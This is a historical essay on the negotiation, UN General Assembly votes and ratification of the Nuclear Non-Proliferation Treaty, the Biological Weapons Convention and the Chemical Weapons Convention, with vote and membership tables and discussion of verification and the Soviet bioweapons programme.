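It is hard to say how many votes the changes won. American officials counted 60 to 80 supporters before the changes and 95 countries voted yes afterwards, but many governments had not yet decided in May, and both superpowers kept lobbying. French diplomats, who had no stake in praising the outcome, thought the concessions "more apparent than real", according to the Wilson Center, a research institute that has published their report. They thought the changes gave delegations under intense pressure a pretext to vote yes.

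The same report, the French Foreign Ministry's *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), found the strongest resistance among black African states, for reasons that had little to do with the treaty's terms. They were angry at the great powers' attitude to South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa ruled, and they resented American pressure to support a treaty that South Africa itself was not ready to sign. Almost all of them asked to postpone the debate until after the conference of non-nuclear states. Fifteen of the 25 states that opposed the resolution or abstained were African.

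### Security Council resolution 255

Many non-nuclear governments wanted to know who would protect them if they gave up nuclear weapons. The treaty does not settle this because the superpowers could not agree. The Soviet Union favoured a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, except members of alliances with nuclear powers. The United States rejected this proposal because it saw it as directed against US alliances.

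Security Council Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June 1968, recognises that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would require the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately. It welcomes the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that is attacked or threatened in this way. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

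The assurance was weak. The United States had told its embassies beforehand that it could not offer "blanket protection" or take on "new legal obligations". In a March note published by the Wilson Center (1968), French government lawyers similarly observed that the guarantees were not binding and left the three powers free to choose their response. They also worried that nuclear-armed members of the Council might use the arrangement to justify preventive war against a state suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

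The United States had wanted the Council to act in June, while the Assembly vote gave it momentum and before the treaty opened for signature. But the abstentions show that governments judged the two votes separately. Pakistan, which had voted for the treaty in the Assembly a week earlier, abstained in the Council on the accompanying guarantee.

### Entry into force and the states that came late

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. American officials had expected so few governments to be ready that they first proposed a ceremony for only the three depositaries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but 62 countries signed that day. This is the best evidence that the Assembly vote helped persuade governments to sign, although signing committed them to little. Several governments that favoured the treaty, including Canada and Sweden, did not sign that day because they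 had not had time to prepare.

To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by the three depositaries and 40 other signatories. Italy had wanted a stricter condition, under which certain countries would have had to ratify. The United States persuaded Italy to drop the idea after calculating that it would give a veto to eleven countries: West and East Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland, Israel, the Netherlands and South Africa. India and Israel have never joined, so under such a rule the treaty would still not be in force.

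The simple count brought the treaty into force sooner than even its supporters expected. In early 1968 British officials thought it "extremely unlikely" that the treaty would take effect before the Euratom countries ratified. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, but Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ratified only in May 1975, once Euratom had its agreement with the IAEA. The Soviet Union had told the Americans privately that it would not ratify until West Germany did, but it settled for West Germany's signature in November 1969.

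Other important states took longer. Japan ratified in 1976 and Egypt in 1981. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling the nuclear weapons it had secretly built. China and France, the two recognised nuclear powers that had stayed out, joined in 1992. Ukraine followed in 1994, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Votes and membership compared

The table lists the 25 states that opposed the resolution or abstained, sorted by the year each joined the treaty. The votes come from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). The last column gives examples of states that voted yes but were slow to join. Its bottom row instead names every state that voted yes and never joined.

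| Joined | Voted no | Abstained | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | None | Central African Republic (1970), Mali (1970), Burundi (1971), Gabon (1974), Rwanda (1975), Sierra Leone (1975), Portugal (1977), Congo-Brazzaville (1978) | Italy (1975), Japan (1976) |
| 1980–89 | None | Uganda (1982), Guinea (1985), Malawi (1986), Spain (1987), Saudi Arabia (1988) | Egypt (1981), Colombia (1986) |
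| 1990–99 | Albania (1990), Tanzania (1991), Zambia (1991) | Burma (1992), France (1992), Niger (1992), Mauritania (1993), Algeria (1995), Argentina (1995), Brazil (1998) | South Africa (1991), Chile (1995) |
| 2000 or later | Cuba (2002) | None | None |
| Never | None | India | Israel, Pakistan |

States that voted yes tended to join the treaty sooner. When it entered into force, more than 40 of the 95 yes-voters had ratified it, but Mali was the only one of the 25 states that opposed or abstained to have done so. The median year of joining was 1970 for the yes-voters and 1988 for the other states.

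A state's vote was a poor guide to whether it would ever join the treaty. All but one of the 25 states that voted no or abstained eventually joined, including all four that voted no, while two that voted yes never have. A yes vote also did not mean that a government had given up on nuclear weapons. Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, four states with a vote in 1968 are known or widely believed to have built nuclear weapons. Of these, India abstained, and Israel, Pakistan and South Africa voted yes.

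All three had expressed reservations. Israel's delegate supported the resolution but asked for changes to the treaty. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and India had announced that it would not. South Africa agreed to vote yes only after American experts had visited to answer its questions, and it made no promise to sign. Voting yes let governments in this position please Washington or avoid standing out without obliging them to sign.

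The difference in speed may only reflect which governments already favoured the treaty. The 25 abstainers also had such different reasons that they do not form a meaningful group. Several African states abstained in protest over South West Africa, had no nuclear programmes to protect and joined within ten years. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep their nuclear options open, and joined only after they had returned to civilian rule and begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

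For some states, a change in security explains the date of joining better than a change of mind about the Assembly does. Tanzania and Zambia, which had voted no, joined in mid-1991, within two months of South Africa. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988, soon after news that it had bought Chinese missiles alarmed the United States.

The Latin American negotiations offer a rough test of whether states joined sooner when they had a say in the text. Mexico, Chile and Colombia formed the working group that met the superpowers in May 1968, and all three could benefit from the changes that followed. Mexico ratified in January 1969, but Colombia did so only in 1986 and Chile only in 1995, so having a say in the text was evidently not enough to make a state join early. Mexico might well have ratified early even without the concessions, since it had also led the campaign for a Latin American nuclear-free zone.

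The roll call leaves out some of the states that mattered most, including West Germany, Switzerland and both Koreas, which were not UN members in 1968. The government in Taiwan cast China's yes vote, and the People's Republic had no seat until 1971. Belarus and Ukraine voted yes as Soviet republics with their own UN seats, and joined the treaty separately only after independence. Most importantly, the table has no unendorsed treaty for comparison. Statistical studies of which states joined, and why, can control for some of the differences between them.

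### Did the treaty freeze an unequal order?

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. They may keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, but all other parties must agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection. India objected in 1967 that a treaty should also stop the nuclear powers from making more weapons. Romania wanted it to end discrimination between the two groups. On this view, the Assembly's approval only made the five states' privilege seem legitimate.

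Supporters reply that non-nuclear states accepted the inequality in return for the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology. The drafting history partly supports this. Article VI exists because non-nuclear states demanded it, and they could point to a resolution that both superpowers had voted for. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that there is an obligation both to pursue disarmament negotiations and to conclude them.

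The changes made in New York support this defence much less. If they were what secured consent, the sponsors conceded little to get it, and the sponsors themselves called the changes cosmetic. The revised Article V, for which Mexico had fought, turned out to have almost no practical value, because no international service for peaceful nuclear explosions was ever set up and governments lost interest in the idea. Article IV has mattered for longer, since governments still cite it when they claim a right to nuclear technology.

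Many non-nuclear states also had their own reasons to accept an unequal treaty. Sudan's delegate said seven more countries could build nuclear weapons fairly soon and each might provoke others. Nigeria still disliked parts of the text but thought African states should sign to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons. A small state could lose more from a nuclear-armed neighbour than from the privileges of five distant powers. This explains why so many governments joined, though they may not have thought the treaty fair. Sudan's delegate called Article VI the most crucial part of the treaty for peace and security, and warned that the treaty could not stand alone.

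The parties had a chance to reconsider in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. On 11 May they extended it indefinitely without a vote. They also agreed on disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension is in some ways better evidence of consent than the 1968 vote, because governments had seen how the treaty worked and knew that the five nuclear-weapon states still had their weapons. But the treaty allowed only an indefinite extension or one or more fixed periods, and the United States campaigned hard for an indefinite extension. Some non-aligned governments had preferred fixed periods, which would have let them make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament, and they gave up that leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

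Since then the parties have had to press their complaints at review conferences, which work by consensus. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, but the immediate obstacles were the Middle East in 2015 and Russia's objections over a Ukrainian nuclear plant in 2022. Whether a conference agrees on a document is therefore a poor measure of how far states still accept the bargain. The expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, is more relevant to Article VI. It expired in February 2026, before the Review Conference scheduled for New York from 27 April to 22 May. Two of the states that had promised to negotiate an end to the arms race thus came to the review with no agreed limits on their arsenals, which weakens the claim that non-nuclear states received a fair return for their consent.

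## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids every party, including the great powers, to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons. In December 1971 the General Assembly commended it by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled most of the text, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this time almost no government resisted. States ratified the convention no sooner than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite the larger majority, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

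### Separating biological from chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their possession. Governments had usually discussed the two together since then, but in 1967 British officials began to consider a treaty on biological weapons alone. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, suggests several reasons. The United States was not yet a party to the Protocol and was using tear gas in Vietnam, which it did not regard as chemical warfare. Egypt, which was a party, was using chemical weapons in Yemen. A chemical treaty would also need intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. Britain could avoid these disputes by leaving chemical weapons out.

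Britain presented the idea in Geneva in August 1968 and a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. The draft began with a ban on using biological weapons. If a party complained of an attack, the UN Secretary-General would investigate and report to the Security Council. The other parties would then help the victim. Britain took this provision from resolution 255, the Council's assurance to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

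Most members of the negotiating committee questioned separating biological from chemical weapons. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a rival draft to the Assembly that covered both. They warned that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Many neutral and non-aligned countries also opposed the separation, according to the research organisation NTI. The United States backed Britain, arguing that a biological ban need not wait for a chemical one. It said that many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had none.

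On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare and ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. A treaty would therefore require little of the United States that it had not already decided to do. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. But throughout 1970 the Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban on biological and chemical weapons.

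The Soviet Union changed its position on 30 March 1971, when it and its allies introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. Zanders writes that those who had opposed separating biological from chemical weapons grudgingly accepted the separation. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate, identical texts based on the Soviet draft.

States that wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons could cite Assembly resolutions that had treated the two together. An Assembly mandate had helped non-nuclear states win changes in the nuclear talks, but these resolutions did not help once both superpowers preferred separate treaties. They were also less specific than the nuclear principles of 1965, asking the committee to keep working on both problems without choosing between the British and Soviet drafts.

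### What smaller states asked for

The identical drafts of August 1971 did not ban the use of biological weapons, provide for investigation by the Secretary-General or promise help for victims. The table compares the main requests that other states made that year with the final treaty.

| Request | Who made it | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with chemical weapons too | Mexico and many non-aligned states | Article IX: parties will negotiate a chemical ban in good faith |
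| Protect the Geneva Protocol | Many committee members | Article VIII: obligations under the Protocol stay in full force |
| Make consultation workable between hostile states | United Arab Republic, Pakistan | Article V: parties may consult through UN procedures |
| Establish the facts before the Security Council makes a political judgment | Netherlands, Nigeria, Argentina, Brazil, Italy, Sweden, Japan | Article VI: parties may complain to the Council, which may investigate |
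| Help victims of a violation | Morocco, Argentina, Italy, Netherlands, Nigeria | Article VII: parties will assist if the Council finds that a violation has endangered a state |

The clearest gain was Article VII, on assistance. On 24 August Morocco proposed humanitarian help for any party endangered by the deliberate use or accidental release of biological agents meant for military purposes. Twelve states submitted a revised draft with an assistance article on 28 September, and the American and Soviet delegates both credited the article to the smaller states. All twelve sponsors were members or allies of one of the Cold War blocs, so they did not include Morocco, Nigeria or Argentina. The new wording also made the duty to help depend on a Security Council decision, a condition Morocco had not proposed.

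This article has had little practical effect. Zanders found that parties hardly looked at it until 2011, and an exercise in 2016 showed that nobody was sure how to invoke it. UN officials said in 2017 that if a state asked for help, they would first have to study the legal and negotiating documents to find out what the UN could do.

The demand for independent fact-finding failed. Nigeria had warned that a permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. Article VI left that possibility open, so five parties can block an inquiry into their own conduct even though all parties have the same duties under the treaty. Smaller states later got part of what they had wanted. By 1990 both the Council and the Assembly had endorsed a mechanism, separate from the treaty, through which the Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or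 biological weapons.

### The vote of December 1971

The Assembly's First Committee revised the text further before recommending it, according to the procedural history that accompanies Tuzmukhamedov (2021), an introductory note on the convention for the UN's legal library. On 16 December the Assembly passed resolution 2826 (XXVI), with the convention attached. The resolution followed much the same formula as in 1968, commending the convention, asking the depositaries to open it for signature and ratification at the earliest possible date, and expressing hope for the widest possible adherence. Four governments that had missed the vote later asked the Secretariat to record them in favour.

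France abstained. Its delegate called the convention a step forward, but he thought it might weaken the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons and found the international controls inadequate. France promised a domestic law against biological weapons and passed one the following June, so it was not abstaining to keep such weapons for itself.

The People's Republic of China took over China's seat only in October 1971 and played no part in the negotiations. The United Nations' *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1971), the voting record of a companion resolution passed the same day, lists China as not voting, so China probably did not vote on the convention either. At the 1972 Assembly its delegate called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

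China and France joined the convention only in 1984. Their delay fits the theory that states join a treaty later when they had no say in drafting it, but both also objected to its contents. They had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty too, even though its terms favoured them. A general distrust of agreements between the superpowers may therefore explain their delay better than anything specific to biological weapons.

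### Why so few states objected

In 1968, 25 states voted against the nuclear resolution or abstained. The main complaint against the nuclear treaty, that it let some states keep the weapon but not others, did not apply to the biological convention in 1971. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep biological weapons. Tuzmukhamedov reads this as ruling out even retaliation in kind.

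Governments also thought they were giving up little. The case for treating biological and chemical weapons separately rested partly on the belief that biological weapons had limited military use. Zanders notes that this belief was hard to reconcile with the demands for fact-finding, since states would hardly need protection against a useless weapon. Still, few governments saw biological weapons as essential to their security, whereas some saw the nuclear option that way.

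Finally, the treaty has no inspections. Western governments considered a biological ban largely unverifiable and did not want to delay it for that reason. Parties would not have to admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories, and negotiators avoided a dispute like the one over Euratom that had held up the nuclear treaty. France did not vote for the resolution because the treaty lacked controls, but their absence probably made the treaty easier for many other governments to accept.

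All three features meant that states gave up little by voting for the convention or joining it, so the result is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. It is therefore hard to credit the near-unanimous vote to the Assembly's involvement or to the fairness of the drafting.

### Ratification and membership

The convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972. To enter into force, it needed 22 ratifications, including those of the three depositaries (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States). Tuzmukhamedov explains that having three depositaries made it easier for states outside the UN, or ones that some governments did not recognise, to take part. But requiring all three to ratify also let any one of them delay the treaty for everyone.

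Nixon submitted the convention to the Senate on 10 August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee set it aside until it could settle whether the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but never ratified, covered herbicides and riot-control agents such as tear gas. In late 1974 the Ford administration tried again to win approval for both agreements. The Senate approved both unanimously on 16 December 1974, exactly three years after the Assembly vote. Ford signed the ratifications in January 1975, and the convention entered into force on 26 March.

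By then the convention had 43 members, according to the think tank SSPC, nearly twice the number it needed. Its larger majority in the General Assembly did not produce faster ratification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty got the 43 ratifications it required in 20 months, while the biological convention took almost three years to reach the same number. This may be because the superpowers had lobbied hard for the nuclear treaty, and a government with no biological weapons had little reason to hurry.

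Almost every state eventually joined the convention. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reports 189 parties as of December 2025. This matches the United Nations count of 187 in 2024 plus Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts the total at 190 after the same two accessions.

Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the convention, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024) lists these states and two others that have since joined. Egypt, Israel and Syria are probably the most important holdouts, given the Middle East's conflicts and history of chemical warfare.

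### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, served as one of its depositaries and was a party from the day it took effect, but it secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the treaty. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that defectors revealed the programme and that the convention's own procedures failed to detect it. An outward sign had come in 1979, when an accidental release from a secret facility caused an anthrax outbreak near the city of Sverdlovsk.

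Other parties could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation, as Nigeria had warned in 1971. Neither the Assembly's resolution nor wide membership could make up for the missing inspections, since other parties had no right to enter Soviet laboratories. By any measure of uptake, the treaty succeeded with the Soviet Union, a major power that had biological weapons and ratified in time for entry into force.

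The convention may still have restrained other states. Richard Guthrie, who reports on its meetings for CBW Events, argues that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared and that the treaty played a major part in this. His claim is hard to test because governments that saw little military value in the weapons might have avoided them even without a treaty.

### Attempts to add verification

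Parties began looking for a way to verify compliance in 1991, when a review conference asked government experts to study possible measures. In September 1994 a special conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate ways of strengthening the convention, according to Dando and Whitby (2025), who were involved as members of civil society. Talks on a legally binding protocol began the next year and collapsed in 2001. The United States rejected the proposed verification method because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues.

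Later in 2001 the American official John Bolton told a review conference that Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya, all parties to the convention, had secret biological weapons programmes. He also accused Syria and Sudan, as the Acronym Institute reported. The convention had no inspectors to check these charges, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American investigators found no active biological weapons programme there.

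In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification. It was also asked to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to support international cooperation. The group works by consensus, and in December 2025 it failed to agree on a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States*, 2025). The parties scheduled more sessions for 2026.

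The latest session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, also ended with only a procedural report, according to CBW Events. The chair had said on the second day that delegates had agreed on 90.6 percent of the draft. That agreement was provisional, because no state is bound by its acceptance of any part until all accept the whole. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the direction of the draft, but that Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. In August the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally binding" in the passages on verification, and opposed letting donors that are not parties to the convention help fund the work. Delegates could not agree on what role consensus should play in the new mechanisms.

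The working group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it must report to the review conference of 2027.

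## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had also promised to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons, which took another two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to make, keep or use chemical weapons, requires them to destroy any they have, and lets international inspectors check. The General Assembly commended it without a vote on 30 November 1992, and it now has more parties than any other treaty on weapons of mass destruction. But its drafters also put states that stayed outside at a disadvantage, which probably explains more of the early growth in membership than the Assembly's approval does.

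### From stalemate to a single text

The Geneva negotiating body had discussed a chemical weapons ban since 1961 and had negotiated under a formal mandate since 1983, according to the committee's last chairman, the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Inspection was the hardest problem because a plant that makes pesticides can resemble one that makes nerve gas, so a credible ban meant sending inspectors into private industry. In 1984 the United States proposed mandatory challenge inspections, which one party could demand on another's territory and the other could not refuse, according to National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Genesis and Historical Development*, an Indian government history. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987.

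Two wars made chemical weapons a more urgent subject. UN experts confirmed their use in the Iran-Iraq War, and in the 1991 Gulf War the coalition feared that Iraq would use them again.

The United States and the Soviet Union had given the Conference finished texts of the nuclear and biological treaties, but they did not do so for the chemical one. Their bilateral agreements on chemical weapons dealt mainly with their own stockpiles, the two largest in the world. In 1989 they signed a memorandum on exchanging data and inspecting each other's sites. In 1990 they agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, destroy most of their stocks and work for a worldwide convention. The United Nations (1993) reports in its disarmament yearbook for 1992 that these talks greatly influenced the negotiations in Geneva.

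Another American decision in 1991 probably mattered more to other states. The United States had wanted to keep a small reserve until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, which would have divided the parties into those allowed the weapons and those not, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It now committed to destroying its entire stock and to giving up chemical weapons even for retaliation once the convention took effect.

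In December 1991 the Assembly urged the Conference on Disarmament to finish the convention within a year. The Conference referred to that resolution when it renewed the chemical committee's mandate for 1992. It had 39 members after German unification, and another 45 states took part in the committee's work. Far more governments therefore followed the drafting at first hand than in 1968 or 1971.

### What the chairman's text offered developing states

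Australia submitted a complete model treaty in March 1992 to show how close the parties were to agreement. Von Wagner then wrote his own drafts, recording what delegates had agreed and proposing compromises on the rest. Many developing countries accepted his text as a basis for work but thought it neglected their views, especially on inspections and trade.

Some delegations wanted to give a state only a few hours to prepare for a challenge inspection, while one proposal would have allowed six months. Some wanted inspections to go ahead without any questions. Others wanted the new organisation's Executive Council to approve each request by a two-thirds majority, to protect states from frivolous or abusive requests. Von Wagner instead provided that an inspection would proceed unless three quarters of the Council's members voted within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state could shield sensitive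 equipment from view, and could take up to 120 hours to give full access if it needed to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. These terms gave some protection to countries that feared harassment, but did not let a suspected state and a few allies block an inspection.

The dispute over trade was about the Australia Group, a set of mostly Western governments that coordinate controls on exports useful for making chemical weapons. Developing countries considered the controls discriminatory and wanted them abolished between parties to the convention, while exporting countries insisted on their sovereign right to decide what they sold. Under von Wagner's draft of Article XI, parties could not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with one another that were inconsistent with the convention's purpose, but they could still disagree about which restrictions those were. In August the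 Group's members also promised to review their controls, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties in full compliance. They set no date, and the Group kept operating after the convention took effect.

Developing countries got more of what they wanted on funding. Some delegations wanted all parties to share the cost of verifying the destruction of weapons, since everyone would be safer. The developing countries replied that this cost might discourage states from joining. Under the compromise, countries with chemical weapons would pay for most of the verification themselves.

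A concession to Russia dealt more directly with ratification. Russia's foreign minister had told the Conference in February that his country could not guarantee it would destroy its weapons within the ten years allowed, and so would find it very difficult to ratify. The final text let a state begin destruction more slowly, ask for up to five more years to finish and, in cases of compelling need, convert weapons factories to peaceful use under strict inspection.

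A group of developing countries proposed further amendments in the summer. Most failed to win consensus, although Africa gained one more seat on the Executive Council. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called on members to accept the text, which they could now only accept or reject as a whole. The newspaper's sources in Geneva said that China and Pakistan feared overly intrusive inspections of their chemical industries and might not sign.

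Either country could have used the consensus rule to block the text, but neither did, and the Conference sent it to the Assembly on 3 September. A veto would have isolated the critics and gained them little, since they could record their objections and still stay out of the treaty.

### A consensus with objections

Germany introduced the Assembly resolution in October. It had 145 sponsors, more than any previous disarmament agreement at the United Nations. Resolution 47/39, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), commends the convention and "calls upon" all states to sign and then to become parties at the earliest possible date. In 1968 and 1971, the Assembly had only expressed hope that states would join the nuclear and biological weapons treaties.

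Delegates revised the resolution but not the convention. The first draft said that the convention would promote trade, technology and cooperation in the chemical sector, while the final version says that implementing it "should" do so. Delegates also added a paragraph on keeping costs down and another recalling the Non-Aligned summit's position on the convention. At that summit, held in Jakarta in September, the movement had called for the convention to enter into force early and for developed countries to lift their restrictions on chemical trade. The developing countries' own organisation had therefore endorsed the convention before the Assembly did.

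The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which hid the doubts of a substantial bloc of states. No Arab state sponsored it. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, told the Assembly that the group's members would have abstained in a vote. They would deal with the convention only as part of an effort to rid the Middle East of all weapons of mass destruction, and only to the extent that Israel responded to calls to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group then had about 20 votes, so a vote might have produced nearly as many abstentions as the 21 on the nuclear treaty in 1968. China complained that the inspections went too far but let the resolution pass.

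These positions did not predict membership very well. Algeria, one of the would-be abstainers, signed the convention on the first day and ratified it in August 1995, well before it took effect, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel sponsored the resolution and signed the convention but has never ratified it, and is the only one of the 145 sponsors that is still not a party.

Some 130 states, more than 70 percent of the UN's membership, signed the convention at a conference in Paris from 13 to 15 January 1993. By comparison, the 62 states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on its first day were about half of the membership at the time. The Assembly's support may have contributed to the turnout, but governments also had a more practical reason to sign quickly. The United States had pointed out in the Assembly that only states that signed early could sit on the Preparatory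 Commission, which would work out how the convention operated.

### Entry into force and the Preparatory Commission

The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but not before January 1995. No particular state's ratification was required, so neither the United States nor Russia could delay the treaty by withholding its own, as the United States had done with the biological convention.

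The Preparatory Commission first met in The Hague in February 1993, three weeks after the Paris conference (Herby 1993, *International Organization for Chemical Disarmament Established in the Hague*). Over the next four years it laid the groundwork for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors would enforce the treaty. Pakistan had warned the Assembly that this phase would carry an "enormous burden", because negotiators had left several issues open. The Commission handed its functions, property and recommendations to the OPCW in May 1997 (Commission documents in OPCW, *Preparatory Commission*).

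Ratification was slow at first. In July 1996, three and a half years after the Paris conference, the British government counted 58 ratifications (parliamentary answer, Hansard, 1996). Hungary deposited the 65th on 31 October, so the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997 (Herby, *Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*, 1997). The United States and Russia, then the only countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, had still not ratified (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997*, 1996).

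Ratification then sped up, from fewer than one and a half a month between the Paris conference and Hungary's ratification to about four a month afterwards. The Arms Control Association counted 87 ratifications by 19 April 1997, which means 22 states ratified in the less than six months after Hungary. The Assembly's endorsement cannot explain the change, because it was more than four years old by then. The approaching entry into force is a much better explanation, because states that missed it would have no vote when the parties met to set up the organisation. However, some of the 22 may have ratified then because they had just finished their domestic legislation.

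### The United States Senate

The Clinton administration called off a Senate vote on the convention in September 1996 because it lacked the necessary two-thirds majority. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, only five days before it entered into force (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997). All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour (National Center for Public Policy Research, *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty*, 1997).

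Supporters argued mainly that the convention would serve American security. According to The Independent, they said a ban would make American troops less likely to face chemical weapons, and rejection would put the United States in the company of Libya and Iraq. One senator argued, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, that without the convention Syria, Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea would have "free rein" to pursue their programmes. He thought a rival bill, which would have relied on American law and policy instead, only reinforced the status quo.

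Opponents thought the treaty would restrain honest countries but not the dangerous ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), published the day before the vote, complained of "egregious flaws" and immense pressure from the administration. Critics doubted inspectors could detect cheating. They also feared that the articles on assistance and trade, which von Wagner had drafted partly to reassure developing countries, would help hostile states obtain chemical technology.

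The two sides agreed on 28 conditions for ratification. They included limits on sharing American intelligence with the OPCW and a requirement for yearly reports to Congress on money paid to it, according to Vote Smart's *Chemical Weapons Convention bill*. Another condition barred inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis, which weakened the verification that critics had called inadequate. Five more conditions would have prevented the president from ratifying, but the Senate removed them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Two of these would have made the United States wait for Russia and for states such as Libya and North Korea to ratify, and if other governments had set the same condition, they would all have been waiting for each other.

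The Republican leader, Trent Lott, decided to support ratification after Clinton promised in a letter to withdraw from the convention if other parties misused its articles on assistance and trade to spread chemical weapons technology.

None of these arguments relied on the Assembly's endorsement. To show that the treaty had a respectable origin, the administration pointed to its American one. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention*, said that the Reagan administration had initiated the treaty and the Bush administration had completed and signed it. A senator may have mentioned the United Nations vote in passing, but it is unlikely to have swayed the Republicans whose votes were in doubt. The deadline did put pressure on them, because the convention was going to take effect with or without the United States. The Senate faced no such deadline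 in 1999, when it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty.

China ratified on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States, and Pakistan, Iran and Russia ratified that autumn. All four had signed in 1993 but waited to ratify, which suggests that they cared more about what their rivals and the largest powers did than about the 1992 resolution.

### Trade, seats and industry

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the risk they pose and restricts trade in them with non-parties. Von Wagner's draft of June 1992 had no specific rules on such trade, but negotiators added them that summer.

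| Schedule | What it covers | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons such as sarin and their closest ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | Forbidden |
| 2 | Ingredients and toxic chemicals made in modest commercial quantities | Forbidden from April 2000, three years after entry into force |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed under conditions; parties were to consider further limits after five years |

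The rule in the middle row was the main threat to a country with a chemical industry. If its government stayed out, its companies would lose customers and suppliers in every member state, and they would lose more as more states joined. The rule had little effect on a country that neither made nor bought the chemicals it covered, and most of the chemical trade by volume is in Schedule 3 chemicals or ones on no schedule.

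Seats in the new organisation also appealed most to industrial countries. Only parties can sit on the 41-member Executive Council, and only their citizens can serve as inspectors. Each region has a share of the Council seats, part of which is reserved for the states with the most significant chemical industries. These states receive the most inspections, so they had good reason to want influence over how inspections were run. A small state had less chance of a seat and less use for one, although von Wagner thought universal membership depended on giving every party a fair chance to serve.

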